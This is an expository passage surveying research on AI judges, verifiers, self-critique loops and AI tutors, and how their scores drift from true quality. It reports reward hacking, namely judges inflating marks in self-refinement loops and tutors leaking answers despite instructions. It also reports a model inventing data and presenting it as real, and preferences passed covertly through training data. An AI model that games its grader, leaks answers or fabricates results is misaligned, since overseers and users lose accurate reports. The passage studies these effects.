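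Human ratings later showed that the selection had other faults. On a 100-point scale, raters placed the translations the program had kept from leading general models within two points of the contest's best systems, but those from a smaller specialised translation model were 14 to 17 points worse. The collection still worked quite well as an answer key. Ranking the contest's systems by their resemblance to it matched the human ranking about as closely as using a key written by people did (a rank correlation of 0.83 against 0.82). However, GPT-5.5 had an advantage because it had supplied 23% of the key, and it came first on resemblance but only eighth with the raters.

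### How good agreement hides poor selection

Kanojia and colleagues found that the three metrics they tried agreed closely across all candidates, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.87. Most of that agreement came from telling usable translations from broken ones. Among the best translations from the 2025 contest, the metrics' correlations with human scores were 0.50, 0.17 and 0.07. A selector chooses among good candidates like these, with the bad ones already ruled out.

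Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the same weakness in a general-purpose judge. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores that came with the data, which many developers would accept. But the judge's choices captured 21.0% of the possible gain over picking an answer at random. If a random answer were worth 60 on average and the best of four were worth 80, the judge's choices would average 64.2. The judge found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

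In a hypothetical case, four answers to an easy question are worth 80, 82, 84 and 86, and four answers to a hard one are worth 20, 22, 24 and 26. A judge gives every easy-question answer 85 and every hard-question answer 25. Its scores correlate better than 0.99 with true quality across all eight answers, but they are useless for best-of-4 because the four answers to each question get the same score.

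Landesberg's judge had a milder form of this fault. Differences between questions accounted for about three quarters of the variation in its scores and four fifths of the variation in the reference scores. Once he removed those differences, the correlation between the two fell from 0.47 to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same question tied about two thirds of the time, and on nearly every question at least two answers shared the top score.

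Rescaling the scores to match the reference better doesn't help, since it leaves their order unchanged. Across five judges, it raised the overall correlation by about 23% but barely changed the captured gain. Easy test cases make the correlation more misleading. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the test, the correlation jumped to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling good answers apart.

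One way to reduce ties is to show the judge two answers and ask which is better. On 7,000 pairs, this cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the captured gain from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, so the 61% is inflated, but both methods were tested on the same pairs. The advantage disappeared in a stricter trial, in which the judge compared all four answers with one another. On 100 questions, GPT-4.1-mini captured 26% of the gain by scoring answers singly and 12% by comparing them. GPT-5 captured 80% by scoring and 69% by comparing, but on only 40 questions. For both models, comparing answers used more than twice as much text as scoring them.

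A later result in translation points the other way. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) reports that round-robin voting between candidates matched human judgment much better than the standard ways of selecting with a metric. Whether comparison helps seems to depend on the judge and the task, and a developer has to test it on the number of drafts the system will produce in use.

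Better judges selected better answers. On a shared set of 500 questions, GPT-5.2 captured 69% of the gain and Llama-3.3-70B captured 19%. In the trial closest to ordinary best-of-n, which used four fresh answers from one model, GPT-4.1-mini captured only 2%, although its overall correlation was 0.70. That trial had only 24 questions and took its reference scores from GPT-5.2, so the 2% is a reason for caution but not a reliable estimate. Landesberg measured how much selection improves the answers, but not how far the winner's score overstates its quality.

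### Retrying until the checker accepts

When a task has answers that are clearly right or wrong, the grader is often called a verifier. The developer lets the generator keep trying until the verifier accepts an answer. The key measure is then the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

Suppose a generator attempts 100 problems. On half of them it is right 50% of the time, and on the other half 1% of the time. The verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. After one attempt at each problem, it accepts about 29 answers, of which 25 or 26 are right. If the generator keeps retrying the problems without an accepted answer, the verifier eventually accepts an answer to all 100, and about 56 of these are right. On the hard half, wrong answers are so much more common than right ones that five out of six accepted answers are wrong, and further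 attempts can't change that proportion. Retrying more than doubles the number of correct answers, but it also widens the gap between the pass rate and the share of problems answered correctly from 4 percentage points to 44.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) and tested it on code. They let models retry short programming tasks until a program passed the tests supplied with the task, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests not used in the selection. Among programs that passed the supplied tests, those by weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. A weak enough model could therefore never match a strong model's single attempt, however many tries it had. When they added a penalty for delivering a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The hidden tests have gaps too, so they probably understate the problem.

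When a grader gives scores, heavy selection can lower the winner's quality, as in Wahi's five-output example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported this effect in an experiment where a large reward model stood in for human judgment and smaller models trained on its verdicts served as graders. In best-of-n, the true score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the constants α and β depend on the grader. This curve rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Larger graders did better. The experiment is old and its "truth" was itself a model, but it gave later work its basic picture of how selection affects quality.

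A verifier that guides a search can cause a different problem by rejecting good solutions before they are finished. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Yu, Li and Wang found that, on maths problems, guided search beat sampling complete solutions independently when there were few samples. As the number of samples grew, its advantage shrank and it eventually did worse, because the verifier sometimes discarded every path that led to the right answer. The final score doesn't show these errors, and someone who inspects only the accepted answers will find the false positives but not the good solutions that were discarded.

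Landesberg also tried a judge on 512 maths problems with known answers. The judge captured about 30% of the possible gain, so a definite right answer to each problem was not enough by itself to make the judge a good selector.

### Proof checkers

If the false-positive rate were zero, every accepted answer in the example of the 100 problems would be right, whether it took one attempt or a million. A proof assistant such as Lean comes close to this. It takes a theorem and proof written in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Confident or polished writing can't get a wrong proof accepted. Unless the kernel has a bug or someone has slipped in an extra axiom, an accepted proof is valid no matter how many attempts failed first or whether the kernel's error messages guided the search.

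On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean among mathematicians, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check. For the rest, readers have to rely on the written argument. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error. A proof checker's kernel would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, if the step was part of the formal proof.

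However, the kernel checks the statement someone typed, which may not be the theorem they meant. For cubes, Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³. If the person typing it forgets the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A search for a disproof will find this immediately, and Lean will correctly accept it, but it doesn't disprove Fermat's theorem. Lean's conventions can cause similar errors, because 3 − 5 equals 0 when both are natural numbers, and 1 ÷ 0 also equals 0.

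A long search is good at finding such slips, since a statement containing one is often much easier to prove or refute than the intended statement. The weak point is now the statement rather than the proof, so it matters who writes the statement. If the generator translates the problem into Lean and then proves its own translation, the score–truth gap can reappear even if every proof is valid. A statement is much safer if someone else finalized it before the search began, or if experts have closely read both it and the definitions it uses.

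When a computer checks a proof, the hard part can be making sure the definitions are right. On October 26 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A checker such as Lean can confirm that an object with certain formal properties exists, but a physicist or mathematician has to judge whether that object is the intended theory. A committee of five outside experts accepted the result in November, in a report by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026).

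## Experiments on critique and revision

A critique shapes the next draft, whereas best-of-n leaves each draft unchanged. In many critique loops, the same model also grades the result. Researchers have tested such loops on essays, translations, tables, arithmetic and whole data-analysis projects. Whether the work seems to improve depends a good deal on who grades the final version.

### A judge that has followed the whole conversation

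Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays by human applicants. One model played both author and judge. The judge marked each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, added an overall mark, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded.

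As a reference point for the judge model's marks, three human raters marked each version using the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions from the same series. With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks and the human marks began close together. The judge's marks then rose and levelled off, while the human marks fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the inflated scores arose because GPT-3.5 was a poor judge of essays. They gave the same essays to an identical judge outside the loop. It received one essay at a time, without the earlier conversation, and its scores were not passed to the author. This outside judge's scores stayed close to those of the human raters. Since the two judges had the same weights, the inflation must have come from the inside judge's place in the loop.

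The researchers also varied how much history each role could see, showing the author and the judge either one or three earlier rounds each. Inflation appeared when both saw the same number of rounds, and it was worse with three than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap between the judge and the human raters was no longer statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues suggest that a model used in both roles misreads the rubric the same way in each, so its edits increasingly introduce faults that it detects in neither role. This doesn't fit well with the result from the outside judge, which presumably had the same blind spots but did not overrate the edited essays. Alternatively, a judge that can see its earlier advice may give credit for following it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. With only 23 essays, a gap that is not statistically significant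 may still be real.

GPT-4 inflated its marks less. The human marks lagged behind the judge's in the middle rounds but rose towards the end. Later work on shared history has mostly studied how models find errors rather than how they award marks, and the effect on finding errors can be the opposite. *When Does a Second Model Help?* describes an experiment in which a second round of review by the same model produced 62% more false alarms. *Cross-Context Review* found an advantage to reviewing in a fresh session, but this advantage is less clear than it looks because the reviews being compared were in different languages.

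### Rising marks for the same mistake

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured "self-bias", a model's score for its own output minus the true score. This is the score–truth gap for a model that grades itself. In the translation test, a perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error subtracted one point and each major error five, down to a minimum of −25. A graduate student marked 50 translations from Yoruba into English, before revision and after ten rounds of it. GPT-4's scores for its own work were 8.1 points too high before revision and 14.6 points too high after. Gemini's gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student's marks showed no measurable improvement in any of the three models' translations.

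One of the test sentences is about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's version instead described "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 scored this version −11, the same as the human score. After two revisions, the error remained, though "At this point" had become "Presently" and "added" had become "elaborated". GPT-4 now gave the sentence a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

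Part of this growth occurred because the loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, which inflates the score as best-of-n does. Xu and colleagues found the same growth without any revision when a model chose among its own translations. LLaMA2-7B's self-bias rose from 8.75 with a single candidate to 20.9 when it picked the best of 32. A loop that accepts every revision would avoid this source of inflation, but it couldn't reject bad revisions.

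The translations did become more fluent and easier to understand over the rounds, according to an automatic measure. In another task, the models had to write a text using about 30 given concepts. GPT-3.5 covered all of them in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% by the fifth round. A simple word search confirmed that this progress was real, although the model's own estimate of it rose faster. Self-bias levelled off after about five rounds in the largest LLaMA2 model but kept growing in the two smaller ones.

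Unlike Xu and colleagues' models, the loops behind some earlier reports of successful self-correction had access to the right answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that these loops used the right answer to decide when to stop. The loop ended as soon as the model got a question right, so the model never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

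Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions right, with four options each. The loop uses the correct answers to send back only the 40 questions the model got wrong, and the model picks another option at random for each. About 13 of these guesses will be right, so the score rises to 73 although the model has not recognised any of its mistakes. Without the correct answers, the loop has to send back all 100 questions. If the model then changes one answer in ten at random, it loses six right answers and gains about one, and the score falls to 55.

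Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how feedback affects revision on school arithmetic. When they told a model to revise without any comments on its solution, it spoiled 69 of 265 correct solutions, and overall accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. Comments from a judge that could see the problem did much less damage, but they still led the model to spoil 29 correct solutions and repair only 23 incorrect ones. With feedback from the answer key, accuracy rose by 3 points and the model spoiled no correct solutions, which was the key's main benefit.

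### Damage from rewriting alone

Arithmetic may be an extreme case, because a finished solution gives the model nothing new to consult. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) uses a task in which the model can look at the original again in every round. The model receives a picture of a table and reproduces it as HTML, the code used to write web pages. The same small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrote the HTML, scored it out of 100 and listed its errors. The loop produced a first version of each table and seven revisions.

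The anchor was a program that compared each version with a correct copy. It treats a table as a tree of rows and cells, counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other, and converts that count into a similarity score between 0 and 1. The same two tables always get the same score. Kim kept the correct copies and the scores out of the loop while it ran.

On 476 tables from company reports, average similarity fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and almost half of the loss came with the first revision. Of these tables, 24% improved and 42% got worse. On 272 tables from a more varied collection, the average hardly changed because gains and losses cancelled out. Of those, 21% improved and 26% got worse.

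The judge's scores were a poor guide to which versions to keep. About 80% of its scores for the company tables were 95 or higher, and when two versions of a table differed, it gave them the same score about half the time. Keeping the version it scored highest was worse than keeping the first version. On the varied collection, the judge's choices captured between 20% and 28% of the possible gain. Because most scores were already close to 100, they had little room to inflate over the rounds, so Kim's experiment is mainly evidence about quality.

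Kim then ran a control in which the generator received its previous version and a general request to improve it, but no critique listing errors. On the 99 company tables that both loops completed, average similarity fell by 0.012 with or without the critique. The generator left the table unchanged in 54% of rounds with the critique and 84% without it, but the additional changes made with the critique did about as much good as harm. Rewriting was therefore a more likely cause of the loss than bad advice.

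If so, telling the generator to leave things alone should help. In a larger follow-up, again without critiques, Kim had it revise the same first versions under two instructions. With a general request to improve, 17 of the 476 company tables lost more than 0.10. With an instruction to keep the table's structure unless the picture clearly showed a mistake, only 4 did. In the varied collection, the numbers were 6 and 2, a difference that could be chance. Average table quality didn't improve under either instruction. The original average loss of 0.012 did not reappear in later runs, so its size is uncertain.

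Similarity to the correct copy is a strict measure, and it is partly arbitrary because it penalizes formatting changes that some readers might prefer. In a typical failure, the first version put a section label in an ordinary cell, as the correct copy did. The judge objected that this hid the table's hierarchy, so the generator turned the label into a heading across the whole row, and similarity fell. Kim examined 48 of the judge's complaints and found that 34 conflicted with the correct copy. Of these, 28 favored formatting conventions different from the dataset's, and only 4 referred to something that was not in the picture.

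Whether revision helps also depends on how much there is to fix. In a smaller trial with other generators, a generator that started badly gained about 0.09 over the rounds, while one that started well lost about 0.06. Kim cites a 2026 study by Farseen Shaikh with a similar result for questions about tables, in which needless corrections could cancel out an already accurate model's gains.

### What the critic needs to know

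Bad advice does matter when the critic lacks the information to judge the work. Kumar and colleagues tested this with requests containing requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a keyword that must appear. A judge commented on 1,080 answers, and the model revised them. The program alone then scored each revision by counting how many requirements it met.

Asking the model to revise without giving it comments raised the share of requirements met by 2.5 percentage points. Giving it comments from a judge that had seen only the answer, and not the request, lowered the share by 14.5 points. The model fixed about as many failures without comments (98) as with them (90), but following the judge's comments led it to break 331 requirements that it had already met, compared with 56 without comments. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of those 331, and the other 146 were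 side effects of changes made elsewhere in the answer.

The damage also built up over three rounds with this judge, with the share of requirements met falling from 85.1% to 68.3%. Few developers would hide the whole request from a judge, but many judges see the user's request but not the developer's standing instructions. Kumar and colleagues imitated this by removing the checkable requirements from the request before showing it to the judge. The judge's comments still lowered the result by 8 points.

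Showing the judge everything made it safe but not very useful. Its comments raised the share of requirements met by 3.8 points, too little for Kumar and colleagues to claim an advantage over asking for a revision without comments. An exact list of the failed requirements worked best, adding 5.9 points in one round and raising the share to 93.1% in the three-round trial.

The same program generated this list and scored the revision, so the most successful coach in the experiment was also the grader. The score still measured the listed requirements accurately, because the program checks them exactly, but it measured nothing else. A model can include a required keyword by adding a clumsy sentence, and nobody measured whether the answers became worse to read.

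Xu and colleagues also obtained real gains from outside feedback. They used a tool that compared each translation with a human reference and reported the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved over five rounds, and in the sentence about the mice the human mark went from −11 to −1. Most of the evidence comes from an automatic measure that compared translations with the same reference the tool had used, so some of the gain may reflect closer matching of that reference's wording.

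Test results and tool outputs have the same advantage as the list of failed requirements. A failed test shows that something went wrong when the program ran, whatever the model thought of the code. These checks still have to cover what the user cares about, and the generator has to act on the results. Kim cites *Feedback Friction* (2025), in which models failed to make full use of even good feedback based on the right answer.

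### Gains measured by the coach

CriticGen, which Du and colleagues trained to both grade an answer and rewrite it, is the best argument for merging the roles on purpose. Its revisions improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse, compared with 69.5% and 10.8% for the small model it was built from. The training therefore helped, but mainly by bringing a small model up to the level of larger ones. Without special training, a model with 14 billion parameters improved 73.8% of answers, and one with 32 billion made only 4.3% worse.

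All these percentages come from GPT-5, CriticGen's own teacher, which judged each revision by the criterion the coach had just used. If that criterion was clarity, a revision that explained one step more clearly but introduced a mistake in another could count as an improvement. People judged only the criteria, rating the relevance of CriticGen's at 3.97 on a five-point scale, against 3.33 for a fixed checklist. Many of the questions were maths problems with known answers, so counting how often a revision turned a wrong answer into a right one would have been an easy independent check.

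*HLER* (2026) describes a system that drafts economics papers and revises them on the advice of an AI reviewer. Over 12 runs, the reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. Clarity rose by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3. This could mean that revision improves the presentation more than the research, or that the reviewer gives higher scores when its advice is followed. Because no one else graded the papers, the scores do not show which explanation is right.

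A coach can also improve the work it comments on without making the system better at anything else. *Reels-RSI* (2026) describes a program that makes short explainer videos and revises its own methods with the help of a judge. The new version scored 3.5 points higher than the old one on the topics used during revision, but 1.9 points lower on topics held back for testing. Direct comparisons between the versions were unreliable because the judge chose the new version all 24 times it was shown second. When the new version was shown first, it won 8 of 12 comparisons on the revision topics and 6 of 12 on the held-back topics.

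Judges can also be overfitted. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a developer who adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a set of 15 software directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, agreement was 51.9%. Anyone who had trusted the 80% figure would have given the judge far too much authority over the loop.

### A comparison with stronger models

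A revision loop gives the generator more time as well as advice, so a fair test has to separate their effects. *AppliedScientist* (2026), a system for revising research papers, has a condition in which the AI reviewer scores every version but the author model never sees the reviews. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, tested seven models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Each model had to find a dataset, analyse it and write a short paper. Each also graded its own projects and those of every other model against a 26-item rubric that the writers could read.

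Each project went through three rounds. A program ran the code and reported failures, the grader scored and commented on the files, and the writer revised the project in a new session. The grader saw only the current files and the program's report, so unlike the judge in the essay experiment, it did not share the writer's history. Over 147 runs, the average score rose from 59% to 76%, with most of the increase after the first revision.

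Alexander then had all seven models mark the first and last versions. The average mark rose from 58% to 73%, excluding each writer's marks for its own work, so the coaches' marks had exaggerated the improvement by only about 2 points. The coach was usually one of the six graders, which makes this figure slightly too low, and all six used the rubric the writer had worked to. Even so, the inflation was much smaller than with GPT-3.5.

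Two controls show how much of the improvement came from the advice. In one, the writer revised its work twice without seeing any marks, comments or program report. In the other, it received the whole allowance of time and tool use at once and submitted a single version. These are the average marks, in per cent, from the six graders other than the writer:

| Writer | First version | Two revisions, no feedback | Two revisions with feedback | One long session |
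|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 90 | 92 | 93 | 90 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77 | 78 | 87 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63 | 81 | 86 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62 | 70 | 71 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 8 | 45 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14 | 31 | 36 | 33 |

The two best writers gained almost nothing from feedback, and they had little left to gain on this rubric. For GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek's model, one long session did nearly as well as the full loop. Haiku 4.5 needed the grader because it often invented data and presented them as real, which earns a zero under the rubric, and it rarely corrected this until a grader pointed it out. The quality of the grader also mattered, as Haiku's final projects averaged 45% when Opus coached it and 36% when it coached itself.

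Much of the change in scores from round to round was noise. When a grader marked the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, and about half of the changes in the third round were smaller than the grader's own variation. In 26 of 294 cases, revision broke a project that had run properly. In 24 of those, the writer had run out of time or tool calls before it finished, so a developer could prevent most of this damage by keeping the last working version.

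Models that marked their own final projects gave them about 9 points more than the other graders did, although the strongest models marked their own more harshly than the others did. No person marked the AI projects. Alexander compared the graders with teaching assistants on 56 student projects, and every model was stricter than the assistants, by 6 to 48 points out of 100. A student therefore could not compare their own mark with a 76% from an AI grader.

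To see what the graders missed, Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a finished project that had averaged 95%. When random numbers replaced the real data, six of the seven graders gave the project zero, but Haiku 4.5 still gave it 100%. The other faults barely lowered the average. It was still 92% when the headline gave a false main result, and also when the tests tested nothing. A writer coached by these graders would have lost only about 3 points for reporting the wrong finding, which is less than the usual difference between two markings of the same project.

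## Experiments on tutoring-style feedback and leaked answers

A tutoring hint is meant to help with later problems as well as the current one. A higher score on the current problem is therefore weaker evidence that the hint worked than a better draft is evidence that a critique worked.

### One problem and three hints

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) train AI tutors on pairs of similar maths problems. In one problem, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the student has to find m² − 2m + 1. The answer is 8, because the equation makes m² − 2m equal to 7.

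Suppose a student solves the equation instead, gets m = 1 + 2√2, and squares it wrongly as 9 by leaving out the middle term, 4√2. The student's final answer is then 8 − 4√2. A tutor could help in at least three ways:

- Give a general method: "Before you solve for m, check whether part of the expression you want is already in the equation."
- Point to the wrong step: "Look again at how you squared 1 + 2√2."
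- Give the answer in disguise: "You know that m² − 2m is 7. What is one more than 7?"

Any of these can get the student to 8, and the student will then get full marks on a retest with the same problem. The second problem in the pair distinguishes them better. The student has to find r² − 5r + 10, where r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0. Someone who learned the general method gets 14 in one line. Someone who only corrected the squaring can still reach 14 by a longer method. Someone who only added 1 to 7 may not know how to start, although a sharp student could work out the general method from that hint too.

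Averages have the same problem. Suppose that in each of two classes of 100 students, 30 can solve a problem before tutoring. A tutor in the first class teaches the method to 40 of the others, while a tutor in the second tells 40 of the others the answer. On a retest, 70 students in each class get the problem right. On a new problem of equal difficulty, 70 students in the first class get it right, but only 30 in the second do.

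The fresh problem has to be as hard as the original. Macina and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each original with new numbers or a new story. They measured how often their simulated student solved each version unaided, and rejected rewrites that were much easier or harder than the original. Scores on a fresh problem can also underestimate learning, because a student may understand a method but not recognise where else it applies.

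When the learner is a language model with fixed weights, a new problem tests whether the hint is useful beyond the original problem, not whether the model has become more capable.

### Asking the same questions again

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeAgent*, built a grader that interviews a model and then coaches it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks the model's answers to three benchmark questions, asks up to three more questions on related material, and writes suggestions. The model then answers the original questions again with the suggestions in front of it. These are the percentages of correct answers on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions:

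| Model | First attempt | With suggestions | With suggestions, but no follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-Flash | 80.1 | 92.8 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0 | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3 | 91.7 | 96.4 | 93.0 |

Shi and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the judge had found real gaps in the models' knowledge. They say the suggestions do not directly provide the correct answers or the background texts. The follow-up questions draw on a map of related concepts, which is meant to make the suggestions address the subject rather than the particular question.

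The safeguard is weaker than it sounds because the judge's prompt, as Shi and colleagues print it, contains no instruction to withhold the correct answers. The prompt includes those answers and asks for guidance "ensuring the LLM can answer correctly for the same questions". The researchers don't report how many suggestions gave the answer away. On a multiple-choice question, even a genuine explanation of one disease may reveal the right option.

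GPT-4.1 gained 7.5 points when it was coached by a copy of itself. The judge's weights held no medical knowledge that the other copy lacked, so the gain must have come from the answer key, the reference texts, the extra questions or a second attempt. The experiment had no control in which the model tried again without suggestions.

Leaked answers are unlikely to explain all of these results, though. Without follow-up questions, the judge still saw the original questions and their answers, but GLM4-Flash gained only 6.4 points instead of 12.7. A judge that only passed on answers would not have needed the follow-ups. On MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles, the suggestions turned 17.5% of Qwen3's answers from wrong to right but also turned 11.1% from right to wrong, which leaked answers alone would rarely do.

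The best evidence comes from a test in which the models answered each question using suggestions written for other questions that shared a medical concept with it. With these suggestions, GLM4-Flash gained 7.1 points, compared with 9.1 from suggestions written for the question itself, and GPT-4.1 gained 5.6, compared with 6.9. Both models therefore kept about four fifths of the gain. Shi and colleagues also found that suggestions helped with the follow-up questions, but this is weaker evidence because the judge had access to those answers too.

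The before-and-after comparison can thus show that the suggestions were useful on these questions, but not how much of the gain came from learning. The second score should therefore not be published as the model's grade. The first score doesn't have this problem because it was measured before any coaching.

In another experiment, the same researchers trained Meta's Llama-3-8B on the MultiHop-RAG test questions. Its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 88.5% on those questions but only from 28.3% to 29.6% on new questions from the first round of follow-ups, which shows that almost all of the 40-point gain came from memorization.

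### Tutors trained on their students' success

A tutor can learn to leak if its training rewards the student's score. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor another model in maths. After each conversation the student tried the problem several times, and the tutor received

reward = share of attempts solved − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0)

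The judges rejected conversations that gave away the solution or were unhelpful in other ways, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A model from a different family measured the leaks on 500 test problems:

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
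| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training on student success alone tripled the leak rate. Tutors with a low penalty often hacked the reward: they stated the solution or gave it to the student in fragments such as "2+3=?", even when instructed not to. The largest penalty almost eliminated the leaks but reduced the student's gain by 15 points. Results for the penalties in between don't follow a smooth trend, so small differences between them probably mean little.

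The loss in learning is smaller than those 15 points. The student answered the same problem again with the whole conversation still in view, so part of the 36.2-point gain came from copying. A penalty that stops the copying lowers the measured gain even if the student learns just as much.

Macina and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the earlier one, changed the test to deal with this. After the conversation, the student receives the fresh problem and can see its own messages, but the word "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote. The gain is the improvement as a share of the possible improvement:

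gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) ÷ (1 − solve rate before)

A student who goes from 20% to 40% has a gain of 0.25. If the student gets worse, the formula omits the division. A judge model also checks the tutor for false statements and for giving away the solution. A tutor that fails either check gets a fixed penalty, whatever the student's result.

With both checks, a 4-billion-parameter tutor had an average gain of 0.25 and gave away the solution in 31% of conversations. Without them, the gain was 0.23 and the leak rate was 61%. Penalising leaks therefore did not detectably reduce the gain on fresh problems.

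Testing the student on a fresh problem removed the reward for giving away the answer, but training still did not penalize doing so. One tutor gave away the solution twice as often as another, even though their students' results were nearly identical. A fresh problem keeps leaked answers from inflating the score, but someone still has to read the conversations to find out whether the tutor leaks them.

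Testing the student on fresh problems helped reduce leaks when combined with the checks. When Macina and colleagues kept the checks but tested the student on the original problem, the tutor gave away the solution in 47% of conversations. This comparison rests on one training run per version, at one model size.

Hiding the tutor's words does not fully prevent leaks either. During development, some tutors stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which left it in the student's own messages. The researchers read conversations to check for such tricks, and they now also instruct the judge to reject tutors that dictate what the student should write.

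Leak rates from different projects are hard to compare. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B gave away the solution in 29% of conversations in the 2025 experiment and 93% in the 2026 one, but the judge and the set-up had changed. The tutor trained in 2025 leaked in 83% of conversations on the 2026 test. The 2026 training rules are also strict. Under them, naming the key method before the student has tried anything counts as a leak, so even the general hint about m² − 2m could break the rules if it came too early. Within the 2026 test, Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 5% of conversations with no special training. A 27-billion-parameter tutor trained with the full method leaked in 9%, the same as the model it started from.

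Other projects handle the trade-off differently. *PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor on a judge's assessment of eight qualities, including control of answer leakage. *StudentSim* (2026) rewards a chess tutor when a simulated student finds a better move in the same position. The tutor could earn that part of the reward by naming the best move, but the reward also takes its explanation into account. The choice of simulated student also matters. When GPT-5.4 played the student during training, the tutor ended up less accurate than one that had received no reinforcement learning.

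Neither Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues nor Macina and colleagues tested their tutors on people. Their student was a fixed copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which makes real mistakes but doesn't get bored, forget over the weekend or copy an answer to finish early. These experiments are good evidence about what a reward teaches a tutor, and much weaker evidence about what the tutor teaches a child. (Teachers who mark their own pupils have been studied directly, in field data.)

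### Preferences that pass through training data

Someone who reads the conversation can see a leaked answer, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) reports a kind of leakage that readers can't see. In one example, researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes comes to prefer cats too. The effect is stronger when the teacher and student were built from the same base model.

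According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights, so how general the effect is remains in dispute.

A coach that only chooses between answers can also pass on a preference. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write the number sequences, while a judge built on the same model and told to love one animal picked the best and worst. Training the student on those choices generally moved it towards the judge's animal, and training it on the reversed choices moved it away. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas. However, the method for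 choosing sequences was unusually sensitive. The researchers scored each sequence by how much the animal instruction raised its likelihood under the judge model, which removes nearly everything else that affects a judge's choices.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that subtraction and trained small students on a single judge's full scores. The students wrote lists of numbers or made-up syllables. The researchers matched each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal, to separate the effect of the preference from other effects of training. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, two failed a validity check and 17 showed a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's animal. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from a different model family.

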